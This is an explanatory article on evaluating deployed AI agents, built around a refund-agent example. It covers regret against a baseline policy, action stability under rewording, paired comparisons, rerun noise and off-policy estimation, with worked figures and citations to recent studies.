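# Regret Against a Baseline Policy and Action Stability Under Small Input Changes: Measuring Brittleness in Deployed Agents

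## What regret and action stability measure

Regret and action stability are two measurements of an agent, a program that receives information, chooses an action, and then receives more information that may depend on what it did. A neural network that plays a video game is an agent, and so is a language model that can look up orders and issue refunds. Regret is the reward an organisation loses by using the agent instead of another automated decision-maker, usually the system that did the job before. Action stability is how consistently the agent makes the same choices when its input changes in ways that should not matter, such as a rewording or a slight error in a sensor reading.

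### A refund agent

Suppose an online retailer has for years handled refund requests with a system that applies fixed rules to the purchase date, the type of item and the reason the customer ticks on a form. The retailer replaces it with a language-model agent that reads the customer's own message, then approves the refund, denies it or escalates the request to a member of staff. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of automated graders, describes a similar agent that must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund terms for that item and confirm eligibility before issuing a refund. That agent must refund exactly the authorised amount if the customer is eligible and escalate if not, whereas the retailer's agent may also deny the request.

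The agent's observation is all the information it has when it acts: the message, the order record, the refund terms, and the conversation so far. Its policy is the rule, possibly random, that it uses to pick an action given an observation. We write π(a | o) for the probability that policy π picks action a given observation o. We call the retailer's written conditions "refund terms" to reserve "policy" for this kind of rule.

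The word "probability" matters because an agent can choose different actions when given the same input. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a request from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after about ten minutes. Over six runs with the same request and rules, the model approved it three times. They had picked their requests because the model went both ways on them, so an even split is not typical. But for a request like this one, the agent's decision can only be described as a distribution over actions.

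A reward is a number that scores what follows from an action. The return is the total reward over an episode, meaning one task from start to finish, often with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, three successive rewards of 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Discounting matters for a robot that runs all day but hardly matters for a refund conversation, where γ can be 1. The value of a policy is its expected return from a given starting point, and J(π) is that value averaged over the tasks the agent will meet.

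The retailer scores each request once, at the end. A decision earns 1 if an auditor would uphold it and 0 if the auditor would overturn it. An escalation earns 0.5, because staff settle the case correctly but their time costs money.

### Two failures that an average hides

The retailer tries both systems on the same 1,000 requests, 100 of which are gift returns, where the person asking is not the person who paid. The counts below are invented for illustration.

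| Requests | Old rules: upheld / overturned / escalated | Agent: upheld / overturned / escalated | Average return, rules | Average return, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift returns (100) | 95 / 5 / 0 | 70 / 30 / 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| All others (900) | 625 / 75 / 200 | 780 / 60 / 60 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Total (1,000) | 720 / 80 / 200 | 850 / 90 / 60 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The agent is clearly better than the baseline overall, scoring 0.88 against 0.82, but it is much worse at gift returns, for which the retailer had written a careful rule. A manager who sees only the overall scores will approve the switch and learn about the problem with gift returns from customer complaints.

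*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measures this sort of loss when a newer language model replaces an older one. It counts a "negative flip" whenever the old model gets a task right and the new one gets it wrong. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the older model solved between 121 and 296 problems, depending on the pair of models, and the newer model failed between 17 and 40 of those. These were small open models, each replacing an earlier one, so the rates are weak evidence of what happens when an agent replaces fixed rules. But there too, the new system can gain more cases than it loses and still fail many that the old one handled correctly.

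The other failure is that the agent's decision can depend on how a request is worded. One customer writes "The jug was cracked when the blender came on Tuesday, I'd like my money back" and gets a refund. Another, with the same order and damage, writes "Blender arrived Tuesday. Jug cracked. Refund please" and does not. Suppose the retailer rewords all 1,000 requests and runs the agent again. Sixty right decisions become wrong and sixty wrong ones become right. The average return is 0.88 both times, but the decision changes for 120 customers, or 12%.

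Evaluators still usually report averages of this kind for agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate, and that standard benchmarks do not report sensitivity to changes in the input. It gives "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as an example of a harmless rewording. But the paper's score for robustness to rewording divides accuracy on reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. The retailer's agent would get a perfect 1 even though 12% of its decisions changed, so an evaluator has to compare the actions themselves to detect the change.

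### Regret against a baseline policy

The baseline policy is the policy the evaluator compares the agent with, here the old rules. Regret is then

Regret = J(baseline) − J(agent),

with both policies facing the same tasks. A positive number means that the agent is worse. The retailer's overall regret is 0.82 − 0.88 = −0.06, so the agent earns 0.06 more per request. On gift returns alone, regret is 0.95 − 0.70 = +0.25. Regret over all requests is itself a difference of two averages, and it misses the gift returns just as the plain score does; it shows them only when the evaluator computes it separately for each kind of request. It also means little against a weak baseline, and the next section deals with how to choose a strong one.

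*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) considers much the same situation, in which a company or hospital already has a strategy in use and its managers will not deploy an untested replacement without some guarantee. It defines a safe policy as one whose true return is certain to be no lower than the baseline's, which means that its regret, as defined here, is certain to be zero or less.

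Published regret formulas do not all subtract in the same order. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) defines regret as V(policy) − V(baseline), where V is a quantity to minimise, such as a loss. Negative regret therefore still means that the policy is better than the baseline. If V is a reward instead, the same formula gives negative values to policies that are worse than the baseline.

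Two other quantities are also called regret. One is the shortfall from the best possible policy, J(best) − J(agent), which Petrik and colleagues define separately and call performance loss. It can never be negative. If the best possible refund policy would earn 0.97, the agent's shortfall is 0.09 and the old rules' shortfall is 0.15. The agent's shortfall minus the old rules' shortfall is −0.06, which is the regret against the baseline. The best policy's value cancels in this subtraction, so we don't need to know it. For refunds nobody does, and a single best policy may not even exist. Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026), in *DRIP-R*, built 40 return requests around ambiguities in Amazon's published return policy, and two people who marked which outcomes were plausible for ten of them disagreed substantially. The cancellation does not solve this problem, because if auditors disagree about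 which decisions to uphold, J is in dispute for both systems.

The other quantity is cumulative regret, which comes from online learning, the theory of algorithms that keep updating as data arrive. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, defines it over T rounds as the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a comparator that makes one fixed choice throughout. Work on bandits, the problem of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, usually states it in rewards, and in *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) the comparator always plays the best action. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) applies the measure to language-model agents, comparing their accumulated loss with that of the best fixed decision in hindsight. In these cases, researchers want to know whether the learner catches up with the comparator. They call an algorithm "no-regret" when its total regret grows more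 slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average per round shrinks towards zero or below. This question does not apply to a refund agent that does not learn after release. If the agent does worse than the old rules by 0.02 per request, its total regret is 20 after a thousand requests and 200 after ten thousand.

Regret also depends on how the comparator is scored, because its actions can change what happens next. The old rules might have asked for a photograph where the agent asked nothing, and the rest of the conversation would then have gone differently. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish policy regret, which scores the comparator on the situations its own actions lead to, from hindsight regret, which scores how an alternative would have done from each situation the agent actually reached. They prefer hindsight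 regret for agents that never stop learning, but acknowledge that it does not rank agents, since each reaches different situations, and that policy regret allows that comparison. A retailer choosing between two systems needs a ranking, so regret against a baseline is policy regret, in which each system starts from the same request and is scored on the consequences of its own actions.

### Action stability

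Measuring action stability starts with a single input, called the clean input, and a set of small variations on it, called perturbed inputs. The perturbation set contains all the variations that count as small. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, write this set as B(s), where s is the true state of the world, and give bounded sensor error as the typical case. Their example is a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position. The error changes the car's observation but not the actual position of the car or nearby walls.

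Refund requests work the same way. The order, the crack and the delivery date stay fixed while the sentences describing them vary. Whether a change is small therefore depends on how it affects the right answer, and the number of altered characters is a poor guide. Turning "arrived on the 3rd" into "arrived on the 30th" adds one character but may move the customer inside the refund window. The perturbation set should exclude that change and include a complete rewrite that keeps every fact.

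Action stability is the degree to which the distribution π(· | o) stays the same across that set. Because it compares distributions, a single run of each wording can be misleading. Suppose the agent approves a request with probability 0.5 however the customer words it. Two runs will disagree half the time, even though the agent is perfectly stable in this sense because the wording makes no difference. The disagreement is rerun noise, which is variation in actions when the same input is run again. Now suppose the agent approves one wording with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.55. "Approve" is the more likely action for both, but the second wording raises the risk of denial from 1 in 20 to 9 in 20.

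Rerun noise can be large. When Borkakoty and colleagues ran four models three times each on a sample of their ambiguous returns, two runs of the same model reached the same outcome between 28.6% and 69.5% of the time, depending on the model. Some of that variation may come from the second language model that played the customer, whose answers also varied randomly. Rerun noise can also account for all apparent sensitivity to wording. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put each version of its clinical dilemmas to three frontier models ten times and found that paraphrases changed the decision no more often than reruns of the identical text.

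So instability under small changes needs to be measured in each agent, and some systems show hardly any. *WenSight-Decision-1 for Direct Decisions under E-commerce Rules* (2026) describes a decision model for online retail that changed its decision in only one of 365 pairs of inputs with the same right answer. The paired inputs differed in the order, labels and spacing of the answer options but kept the customer's words the same, so the result is good evidence of stability under formatting changes but weak evidence of stability under rephrasing.

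A stable agent can still perform badly. An agent that denies every request, for example, is perfectly stable but has very high regret. An unstable agent may not lose any reward overall. The retailer's agent changed 120 decisions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. A brittle policy is one whose results fall sharply under small input changes that would barely affect the results of a sound policy. Changed actions are a reason to look for brittleness, but the evaluator still has to check how they affect reward.

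### Where the two ideas come from

Regret comes from decision theory. Orabona traces it to the statistician Leonard Savage's 1951 review of a book by Abraham Wald, which proposed comparing the utility of an action with that of the best action available in the same circumstances. Savage called the difference "loss" and disliked the word "regret", which seemed to him "charged with emotion". John Milnor apparently introduced the name that same year. In 1957 James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games, and online learning grew out of that line of work.

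Sensitivity to inputs is an old concern in control engineering, because a controller acts on instrument readings that always carry some error, and a small error should not produce a violent correction. The concern reached neural-network agents in 2017. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) altered the screen images given to networks trained to play four Atari games. The method changes each pixel by at most a tiny amount, in whichever direction most disturbs the network's preferred action. In many cases a change of 0.001, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, cut the score by half or more. That is less than one step of grey in an ordinary 8-bit image, so the altered picture would be identical to the original once stored in that format. In one example, the Pong player misses the ball. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*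 (2017), a concurrent and independent study, also fooled a Pong-playing network with very small changes. Both studies chose their changes to do harm, which is a much harsher test than a customer phrasing things differently.

Regret and action stability developed separately, and there is no standard way to measure them together. Recent studies also measure stability differently. Rabanser and colleagues compare accuracy before and after rewording, while the clinical study counts changed decisions and compares them with changes across reruns. Measuring both regret and stability for a refund agent requires choosing the baseline, the rewards, the perturbation set and the number of reruns, which the following sections discuss.

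## Choosing a baseline and measuring regret by running both policies

Regret depends on the baseline as much as on the agent. The retailer's agent has regret of −0.06 against the old rules, but it might have positive regret against the retailer's best staff, and its regret would be far lower against a system that approved refunds at random. The most direct way to measure regret is to run the agent and the baseline on the same tasks, in a simulator or a test copy of the real system. An evaluator who cannot run one of them has to estimate its return from logs, which is harder and less certain.

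### Candidate baselines

The system already in use is the obvious baseline, because the organisation will keep it if the agent fails the test. But that system may be poor, in which case beating it proves little. An evaluator should also use the strongest alternative the organisation could realistically run as a second baseline.

| Baseline | What positive regret means | What negative regret leaves open |
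|---|---|---|
| System in use | Switching would lose reward | Whether some cheap alternative beats both |
| Simple heuristic | The agent is worse than a few fixed rules | Nearly everything, if the heuristic is poor |
| Known algorithm | The agent handles a solved problem badly | Whether the algorithm suits the real task |
| Human expert | The agent cannot yet replace the expert | Whether the expert had the same information and time |
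| Previous model | The update made things worse | Whether both models are bad |
| Optimal play | Some reward is still within reach | (Regret cannot be negative) |

The choice of baseline can determine whether regret is positive or negative. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) further trained Plan-R1, an existing motion planner for self-driving cars, against adversarial simulated traffic. On InterPlan, a benchmark of difficult encounters with other vehicles, the new planner scored 58.74 and Plan-R1 scored 56.64, so regret against the previous model is −2.10 points. PDM-Closed, a planner built on hand-written rules, scored 69.64, so regret against it is +10.90 points. On another hard test, in which the surrounding traffic does not react to the car, the new planner scored 80.05 and PDM-Closed scored 65.08. The strongest baseline on one kind of task can be weak on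 another, so the evaluator has to compare baselines on each kind of task that matters.

A human baseline needs a description of the human. Researchers who train agents on Atari games usually rescale the scores so that random play gets 0 and an "average" human gets 1. Agarwal and Castro (2022), in *RLiable*, warn that a few very high scores can dominate the mean. An agent that scores 3.0 on one game and 0.2 on another averages 1.6, which is apparently better than a human, although it is far below human level on the second game. Agarwal and Castro recommend the optimality gap, which counts only shortfalls below 1. The same agent has a gap of (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4. This amounts to regret against the average human with negative values set to zero before averaging, and an evaluator can calculate it against any other baseline.

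For small games, a computer can work out optimal play, and only a baseline of this kind shows how far an agent falls short of the best possible play. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had six language models play 100 games of tic-tac-toe each against a perfect opponent. They checked every move with an exact solver, excluding positions where all legal moves were equally good. The share of optimal moves ranged from 88.0% for GPT-5 nano to 99.5% for Gemini 3 Flash.

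An agent that keeps learning after release needs a new comparison after every update. Khanna, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2023), in *Never Worse, Mostly Better*, call a learning algorithm externally stable if, with high probability, its expected return stays at or above that of an outside benchmark in every episode. This condition is strict, because an agent that is far better on average still fails it if its expected return drops below the benchmark after a single update.

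### How a weak baseline makes an agent look good

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a task for which a good algorithm has existed for decades. A language model repeatedly chooses which of two other systems, called peers, will answer an arithmetic question. Each peer answers correctly with a fixed probability that the model does not know. The model sees each peer's record so far and must decide whether to stay with the one that has done better or try the other again in case its early failures were bad luck.

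The standard algorithm is UCB, short for upper confidence bound. It gives each peer a score and picks the higher one:

score = success rate so far + √(ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of questions the peer has received. Suppose that after 20 rounds peer A has answered 10 of 16 questions correctly and peer B has answered 2 of 4. A's score is 0.625 + 0.433 = 1.06 and B's is 0.5 + 0.865 = 1.37, so UCB sends the next question to B despite its lower accuracy. The bonus shrinks as B receives more questions, so B's score depends increasingly on its accuracy.

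The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with two peers that succeed with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. They measured cumulative regret against always choosing the better peer, so each choice of the worse one adds 0.2. Subtracting UCB's cumulative regret from each of these figures gives the regret against UCB. They also counted runs with "lock-in", in which the worse peer got most of the last ten questions.

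| Who chooses the peer | Regret against the better peer | Regret against UCB | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a prompt only | 20.0 | 10.2 | 50.0% |
| Model with the UCB formula | 13.5 | 3.7 | 23.3% |
| Model with computed UCB scores | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.0% |
| UCB itself | 9.8 | 0 | 0.0% |

A random-choice baseline picks the worse peer half the time, which adds 0.1 to regret per round on average. A regret of 20.0 takes 100 wrong choices, so these runs must have been longer than the 50 rounds of the study's main experiment. If they lasted 200 rounds, random choice would also average a regret of 20. The model with the formula would then beat random choice by 6.5 and lose to UCB by 3.7. An evaluator who compared the model only with random choice would call it a success and miss that UCB does better with a few lines of code and no language model.

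Choi and colleagues score their methods against random choice in a larger experiment, where ten copies of the model hold different documents and choose partners to consult. Copies that relied on a prompt to balance old and new partners did worse than random choice. Because random choice is a weak baseline, losing to it is strong evidence of a problem, although beating it is only weak evidence of skill.

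Rada and Lisý found the same contrast in Connect Four. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all ten games against an opponent that moved at random, but none won a game against a tree-search program that still makes occasional mistakes. Testing against the random opponent alone would have shown only that the models know the rules. The comparator here is the opponent, so the results are win rates rather than differences in returns.

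### Which course of events the baseline faces

Hindsight regret, which scores the baseline from the situations the agent reached, can be far smaller than policy regret, which lets the baseline act from the start. Suppose the old refund rules do well on gift returns because they always ask for the giver's order number first. The agent skips that question in 40 of the 100 gift returns, so it has no order to look at when it decides. The old rules would have no order to look at either if they took over at that point, so hindsight regret doesn't count the harm from skipping the question.

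If the old rules had handled the same 40 customers from the first message, they would have asked for the order number and averaged a return of about 0.95. The agent guesses without the number and gets 19 of the 40 right, an average of 0.475, so its regret is about 0.475. Starting the comparison at the moment the agent guesses would understate its regret as 0.025, because the old rules would have no order number at that point and would escalate, for a return of 0.50.

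The small figure is hindsight regret, measured at the moment of decision, and the large one is policy regret. Bowling and Elelimy point out that hindsight regret can be estimated from the agent's own record, provided the agent acts randomly enough to have sometimes tried what the alternative would do. But when the comparison starts late in the episode, hindsight regret leaves out the damage already done.

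Recordings of human behaviour make poor baselines for a related reason. Nie and colleagues list scores for replaying the path a human driver took. On one test set, the replay scores 93.53 when the other cars also follow their recordings, but 80.32 when they react to their surroundings. The score drops because a recording cannot brake for a car that has moved from its recorded position. On InterPlan the replay scores 14.76, and almost any planner would have negative regret against it. A human baseline has to be a person, or a model of a person, that can respond to other cars.

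### Pairing tasks and random events

Nie and colleagues run the new planner and a fixed reference planner through the same scene with the same simulated adversarial agents, and define regret as the reference's score minus the new planner's. They do this because the raw score mostly reflects how hard the scene is. Suppose the new planner scores 30 at a blocked junction and 85 on an open road, while the reference scores 25 and 95. The new planner's regret is −5 at the junction and +10 on the open road, so it does worse than the reference only on the open road, even though its raw score is much lower at the junction.

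Pairing also makes the overall estimate more precise. The variance of a difference is

Var(baseline − agent) = Var(baseline) + Var(agent) − 2 Cov(baseline, agent).

The covariance is positive when the two policies tend to succeed on the same tasks, and this lowers the variance of the regret estimate. If each policy gets its own random set of tasks, the covariance is zero and the evaluator loses that reduction.

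Suppose a baseline and an agent each attempt the same 200 tasks once.

| | Agent solves | Agent fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline solves | 146 | 14 | 160 |
| Baseline fails | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

Regret is 0.80 − 0.84 = −0.04, or −4 percentage points. With success scored as 1 and failure as 0, the baseline's variance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.160 and the agent's is 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134. The covariance is the share of tasks that both solve minus the product of the two success rates: 0.73 − 0.672 = 0.058. This gives

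- unpaired standard error: √((0.160 + 0.134) / 200) = 0.038, or 3.8 points;
- paired standard error: √((0.160 + 0.134 − 0.116) / 200) = 0.030, or 3.0 points.

The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −9.9 to +1.9 points with pairing and from −11.5 to +3.5 without it. Matching the paired precision with different tasks for each policy would take about 330 tasks per policy. The paired interval still includes zero, so these 200 tasks are not enough to tell whether the agent is better.

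Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a way to estimate the paired standard error when a published comparison reports only the two averages. Across many pairs of language models, the paired variance was close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's success rate. Here, using the baseline's success rate as p gives a standard error of 2.8 points, close to the true 3.0. Wang tested this only on tasks with right and wrong answers, so it may fail for other kinds of reward.

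In a simulator, the evaluator can also pair random events by running both policies with the same seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. Both policies can then face the same traffic or customers. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared learned tax policies with and without a basic income in a simulated economy of 100 households. Over 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two policies' outcomes were between 0.68 and 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to +0.018 without it, so the effect could be distinguished from chance only with pairing.

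If the two policies' results have equal variance and correlation ρ, each paired run gives as much precision as 1/(1 − ρ) independent ones, so a correlation of 0.9 is equivalent to ten times as many runs. Zero correlation brings no gain. Negative correlation, which could occur if one policy does well in heavy traffic and the other in light traffic, makes shared seeds worse than separate ones. Sharing a seed does little to align the answers of two different language models, so in that case the benefit comes from sharing the task and the simulated user.

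### Lost tasks and repeated runs

In the 200-task example, the agent failed 14 tasks that the baseline solved, 7% of the total. Sheng and Lu instead divide such losses by the number of tasks the baseline solved, which gives 14/160, or 8.75%, so an evaluator should state the denominator. Either figure is worrying next to a gain of four points. But some of these losses may be due to chance, either in the baseline's success or in the agent's failure.

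If two identical policies each succeed on any task with probability 0.8, independently on every run, the chance that the first succeeds and the second fails is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The reverse is equally likely, so over 200 tasks an evaluator would expect 32 losses and 32 gains even though the policies are identical.

Real tasks vary in difficulty, which lowers the figure. If two identical policies always solve 66% of tasks, never solve 6%, and solve the other 28% half the time, they also average 80%, but they would show losses on 0.28 × 0.25 = 7% of tasks. The 14 lost tasks in the example could therefore come from an agent that has lost no ability. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired successes and failures, treats each outcome as fixed. The test therefore doesn't estimate how many tasks would change outcome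 on a rerun.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) reports two runs of the same unaided agents on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks. The two runs had the same outcome on 84%, 80% and 88% of tasks, depending on the model. If each run did better on half of the remaining tasks, comparing one run with the other would show losses on 8%, 10% and 6% of tasks, even though the agent was the same in both.

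That paper then repeats its main comparison using only the tasks on which the baseline's two runs agreed. This restriction can favour one method over another, although the paper argues that it cannot. On tasks that the baseline solves with probability 0.2, both runs fail 64% of the time and both succeed 4% of the time, so the baseline's success rate on the tasks that are kept appears to be 4/68, or 6%. A fresh run of the same policy on those tasks would still succeed 20% of the time and would look 14 points better. On easy tasks, the fresh run would look worse than the baseline.

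Overall scores also vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of software-repair agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next word or word fragment. One agent ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Small numerical differences on the server can change one early choice, which then alters the rest of the run. A regret of two or three points from one run of each policy may therefore be due to chance. Scores on single tasks can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

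Repeated runs let the evaluator estimate each policy's success rate on each task. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) borrows the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, which divides a change by its standard error and counts it as reliable if the ratio exceeds 1.96. If the baseline solves a task in 9 of 10 runs and the agent in 5 of 10, the standard error is √(0.09/10 + 0.25/10) = 0.18 and the ratio is 2.2, so the loss looks real. With 4 of 5 against 2 of 5, the difference is still 0.4 but the ratio is only 1.4. Over 200 tasks, this threshold would flag about ten by chance, so the flagged tasks should be rerun before anyone tries to fix the agent. A check that takes fewer runs is to run the baseline twice and count the tasks it solves the first time but not the second. If there are 12, an agent with 14 losses gives little reason for concern.

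For estimating regret itself, adding new tasks helps more than repeating runs on the same ones. Wang splits the variance of a paired difference into D, from real differences between tasks, and P, from rerun noise. With N tasks and K runs of each policy per task, the standard error is √((D + P/K)/N). If the 200 tasks behave like the mixture above, P is about 0.14 and D about 0.04. Five runs per task would cut the standard error from 3.0 to 1.8 points, while the same number of runs spread over 1,000 tasks would cut it to 1.3. But repeats help a lot when good tasks are scarce, as they often are. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, Wang estimates that single unpaired runs can detect a difference of about 11 points, while pairing and averaging together lower this to between 2 and 4. Repeats are also the only way to tell which tasks the agent has really lost.

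Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance, because two training runs of the same method give different policies. An operator who will deploy a single trained network needs repeated episodes of that network, and also needs several training runs if they will retrain it every month. Agarwal and Castro found that some published improvements on Procgen, a set of computer-generated games, had only a 50% to 70% chance of being improvements.

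### Finding the states where regret arises

The performance difference lemma divides an episode's total regret among its steps, so that the loss can be traced to particular actions. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) attributes the lemma to a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford and gives a version for fixed-length episodes. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves it for infinite episodes with discounted rewards.

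Let V(s) be the baseline's expected return from state s onwards. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if someone takes action a in state s and the baseline takes over afterwards. Then

Regret = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ) ) ],

where the states and actions come from running the agent. Each term is the cost of letting the agent make one move on the baseline's behalf.

The proof uses the fact that, on average, Q(sₜ, aₜ) equals the reward rₜ plus γV(sₜ₊₁). When we substitute this into the sum, −γV(s₁) from the first step cancels +γV(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. This leaves V(s₀) minus the agent's discounted rewards, which averages J(baseline) − J(agent). The sum therefore gives the full policy regret, even though the lemma follows the agent's trajectory.

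Applied to the 100 gift returns, it gives the following.

| Agent's move | Share of cases | V | Q | Loss | Contribution to regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the order number | 60% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Skips the question | 40% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Decides with the number | 60% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Decides without the number | 40% | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 0.01 |

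The contributions add up to 0.25, the regret on gift returns, and 0.18 of that comes from a question that the agent failed to ask. A reviewer who read only the final decisions would find 30 wrong ones and might try to improve the agent's judgement instead of getting it to ask the question.

To estimate V, the evaluator saves a state and lets the baseline finish from there several times. To estimate Q, the evaluator returns to the saved state, lets the agent make one move, and has the baseline finish again. This needs a simulator that can restore states and a baseline that can take over partway through a run.

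The losses also depend on how the baseline would finish the task. Suppose the agent could identify the order from the customer's description. Skipping the question would still count as a loss of 0.45, because the old rules could not have managed without the number, and the agent would make up that loss at the decision step. The total would be right, but the evaluator would have to read the two steps together. With optimal play as the baseline, every loss is zero or more, so no step can offset a loss at another. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) uses this form. Counting non-optimal moves, as in the tic-tac-toe test, is rougher because it ignores the size of each mistake.

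When an agent does better than the baseline in some states and worse in others, a combination of the two policies may beat both. Khanna and colleagues prove that a system that always follows the policy with the higher value in the current state does at least as well as either policy alone.

### Costs, time limits and errors in the reward

A fair comparison includes what each policy costs to run. Suppose a point of reward is worth $6 to the retailer, so the half point lost on an escalation represents $3 of staff time. The old rules cost almost nothing to run, while the agent costs 15 cents a request, or 0.025 points. Including this cost raises the agent's regret from −0.06 to −0.035. If the agent cost 36 cents a request, its regret would be zero and it would have no advantage over the old rules.

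Some harms are harder to weigh against other outcomes. The training objective of Nie and colleagues subtracts weighted penalties for collisions and other safety failures from a reward for progress, and a single total like this can hide a trade-off. In one test with simulated traffic, the new planner's overall driving score was 77.67 and Plan-R1's was 75.86. The new planner did better on collisions (93.38 to 89.15) but worse on progress (83.60 to 87.93), so its regret against Plan-R1 was −1.81 overall and +4.33 on progress. Computing regret for each component before combining them lets an evaluator see such trade-offs.

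Time limits can distort measured regret when one policy often runs out of time. Suppose an agent finishes 120 of 200 tasks and solves 108 of them, while the baseline finishes all 200 and solves 160. The agent succeeds on 90% of the tasks it finishes and the baseline on 80%, so regret seems to be −10 points. If unfinished tasks count as failures, the agent's success rate falls to 54% and regret is +26 points. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that 42% of the agent configurations it tested finished in some runs but not in others, and warns that rankings based on completed runs can depend on which runs finished.

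Sheng and Lu discard answers that hit their length cap, because a truncated answer is scored as wrong even if the full answer would have been correct. Discarding them makes sense in a study of which answers change between model versions. An operator whose live system has the same cap should count the truncated answers, because customers will receive them.

Errors in the reward matter most when they affect the two policies differently. If a grader mislabels a random 10% of all outcomes, the measured difference between the policies shrinks by a fifth, from −4 points to −3.2 in the 200-task example. But if the grader rejects 3% of the agent's correct answers because of their format and none of the baseline's, the agent loses about five of its 168 successes and regret moves to −1.5. Checking a sample of each policy's graded outcomes by hand would reveal this uneven error.

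The reward may also be wrong because nobody is sure what the outcomes are worth. In *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) study agents that learn from an expert's demonstrations, where many reward functions could explain what the expert did. One of the measures they consider, "baseline regret", compares the agent's expected return with the expert's under each plausible reward function. They subtract in the opposite order from the one used here, so their negative values are bad. As with a reference planner, comparing with the expert means that a reward function under which every policy scores badly does not count against the agent. They then weigh the average result against the average of the worst cases.

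The retailer can do this with the old rules as the baseline. So far an overturned decision has scored 0, but it may do lasting harm to the customer's trust. If each one scores −w instead, the regret per request becomes −0.06 + 0.01w, because the agent had 90 decisions overturned and the rules had 80. With w at 0, 5 or 10, regret is −0.06, −0.01 or +0.04. If the three values are equally likely, the average is −0.01, which slightly favours the agent, while the worst case favours the old rules. The sign changes at w = 6, so before running any more tests the retailer should find out whether the harm from a wrong refund decision is more than six times the benefit of a right one.

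## Estimating regret when one policy cannot be run

Often an organisation cannot run both policies on the same tasks. The retailer may have years of records from the old rules but no test copy of its shop, and it may not want an untested agent to pay out real money. It can find the baseline's return by averaging the returns in its log, but it has to estimate the agent's return from the same records. Estimating one policy's return from data recorded while another policy was acting is called off-policy evaluation.

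### Reweighting the baseline's decisions

The standard method is importance weighting, which gives a logged decision more weight if the agent would make it more often than the baseline did. The weight of action a on observation o is

w = π_agent(a | o) / π_baseline(a | o).

Averaging the weighted returns gives the agent's expected return, because the baseline's probability cancels:

Σₐ π_baseline(a | o) · w · r(a) = Σₐ π_agent(a | o) · r(a).

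Suppose the old system approves requests for damaged goods with probability 0.9 and escalates them with probability 0.1, as a random spot check. The agent would choose each action with probability 0.5. An approval has weight 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and an escalation 0.5/0.1 = 5. In an invented log of 1,000 requests, auditors uphold 720 of the 900 approvals, and each escalation earns 0.5 as before.

| Logged action | Requests | Total return | Weight | Weighted return |
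|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 900 | 720 | 0.56 | 400 |
| Escalate | 100 | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 770 | | 650 |

The baseline earns 0.77 per request and the agent would earn an estimated 0.65, so regret is about +0.12.

This estimate depends heavily on the 100 escalations, which carry half the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative. Here it is 1,000²/2,778 = 360, or 36% of the data.

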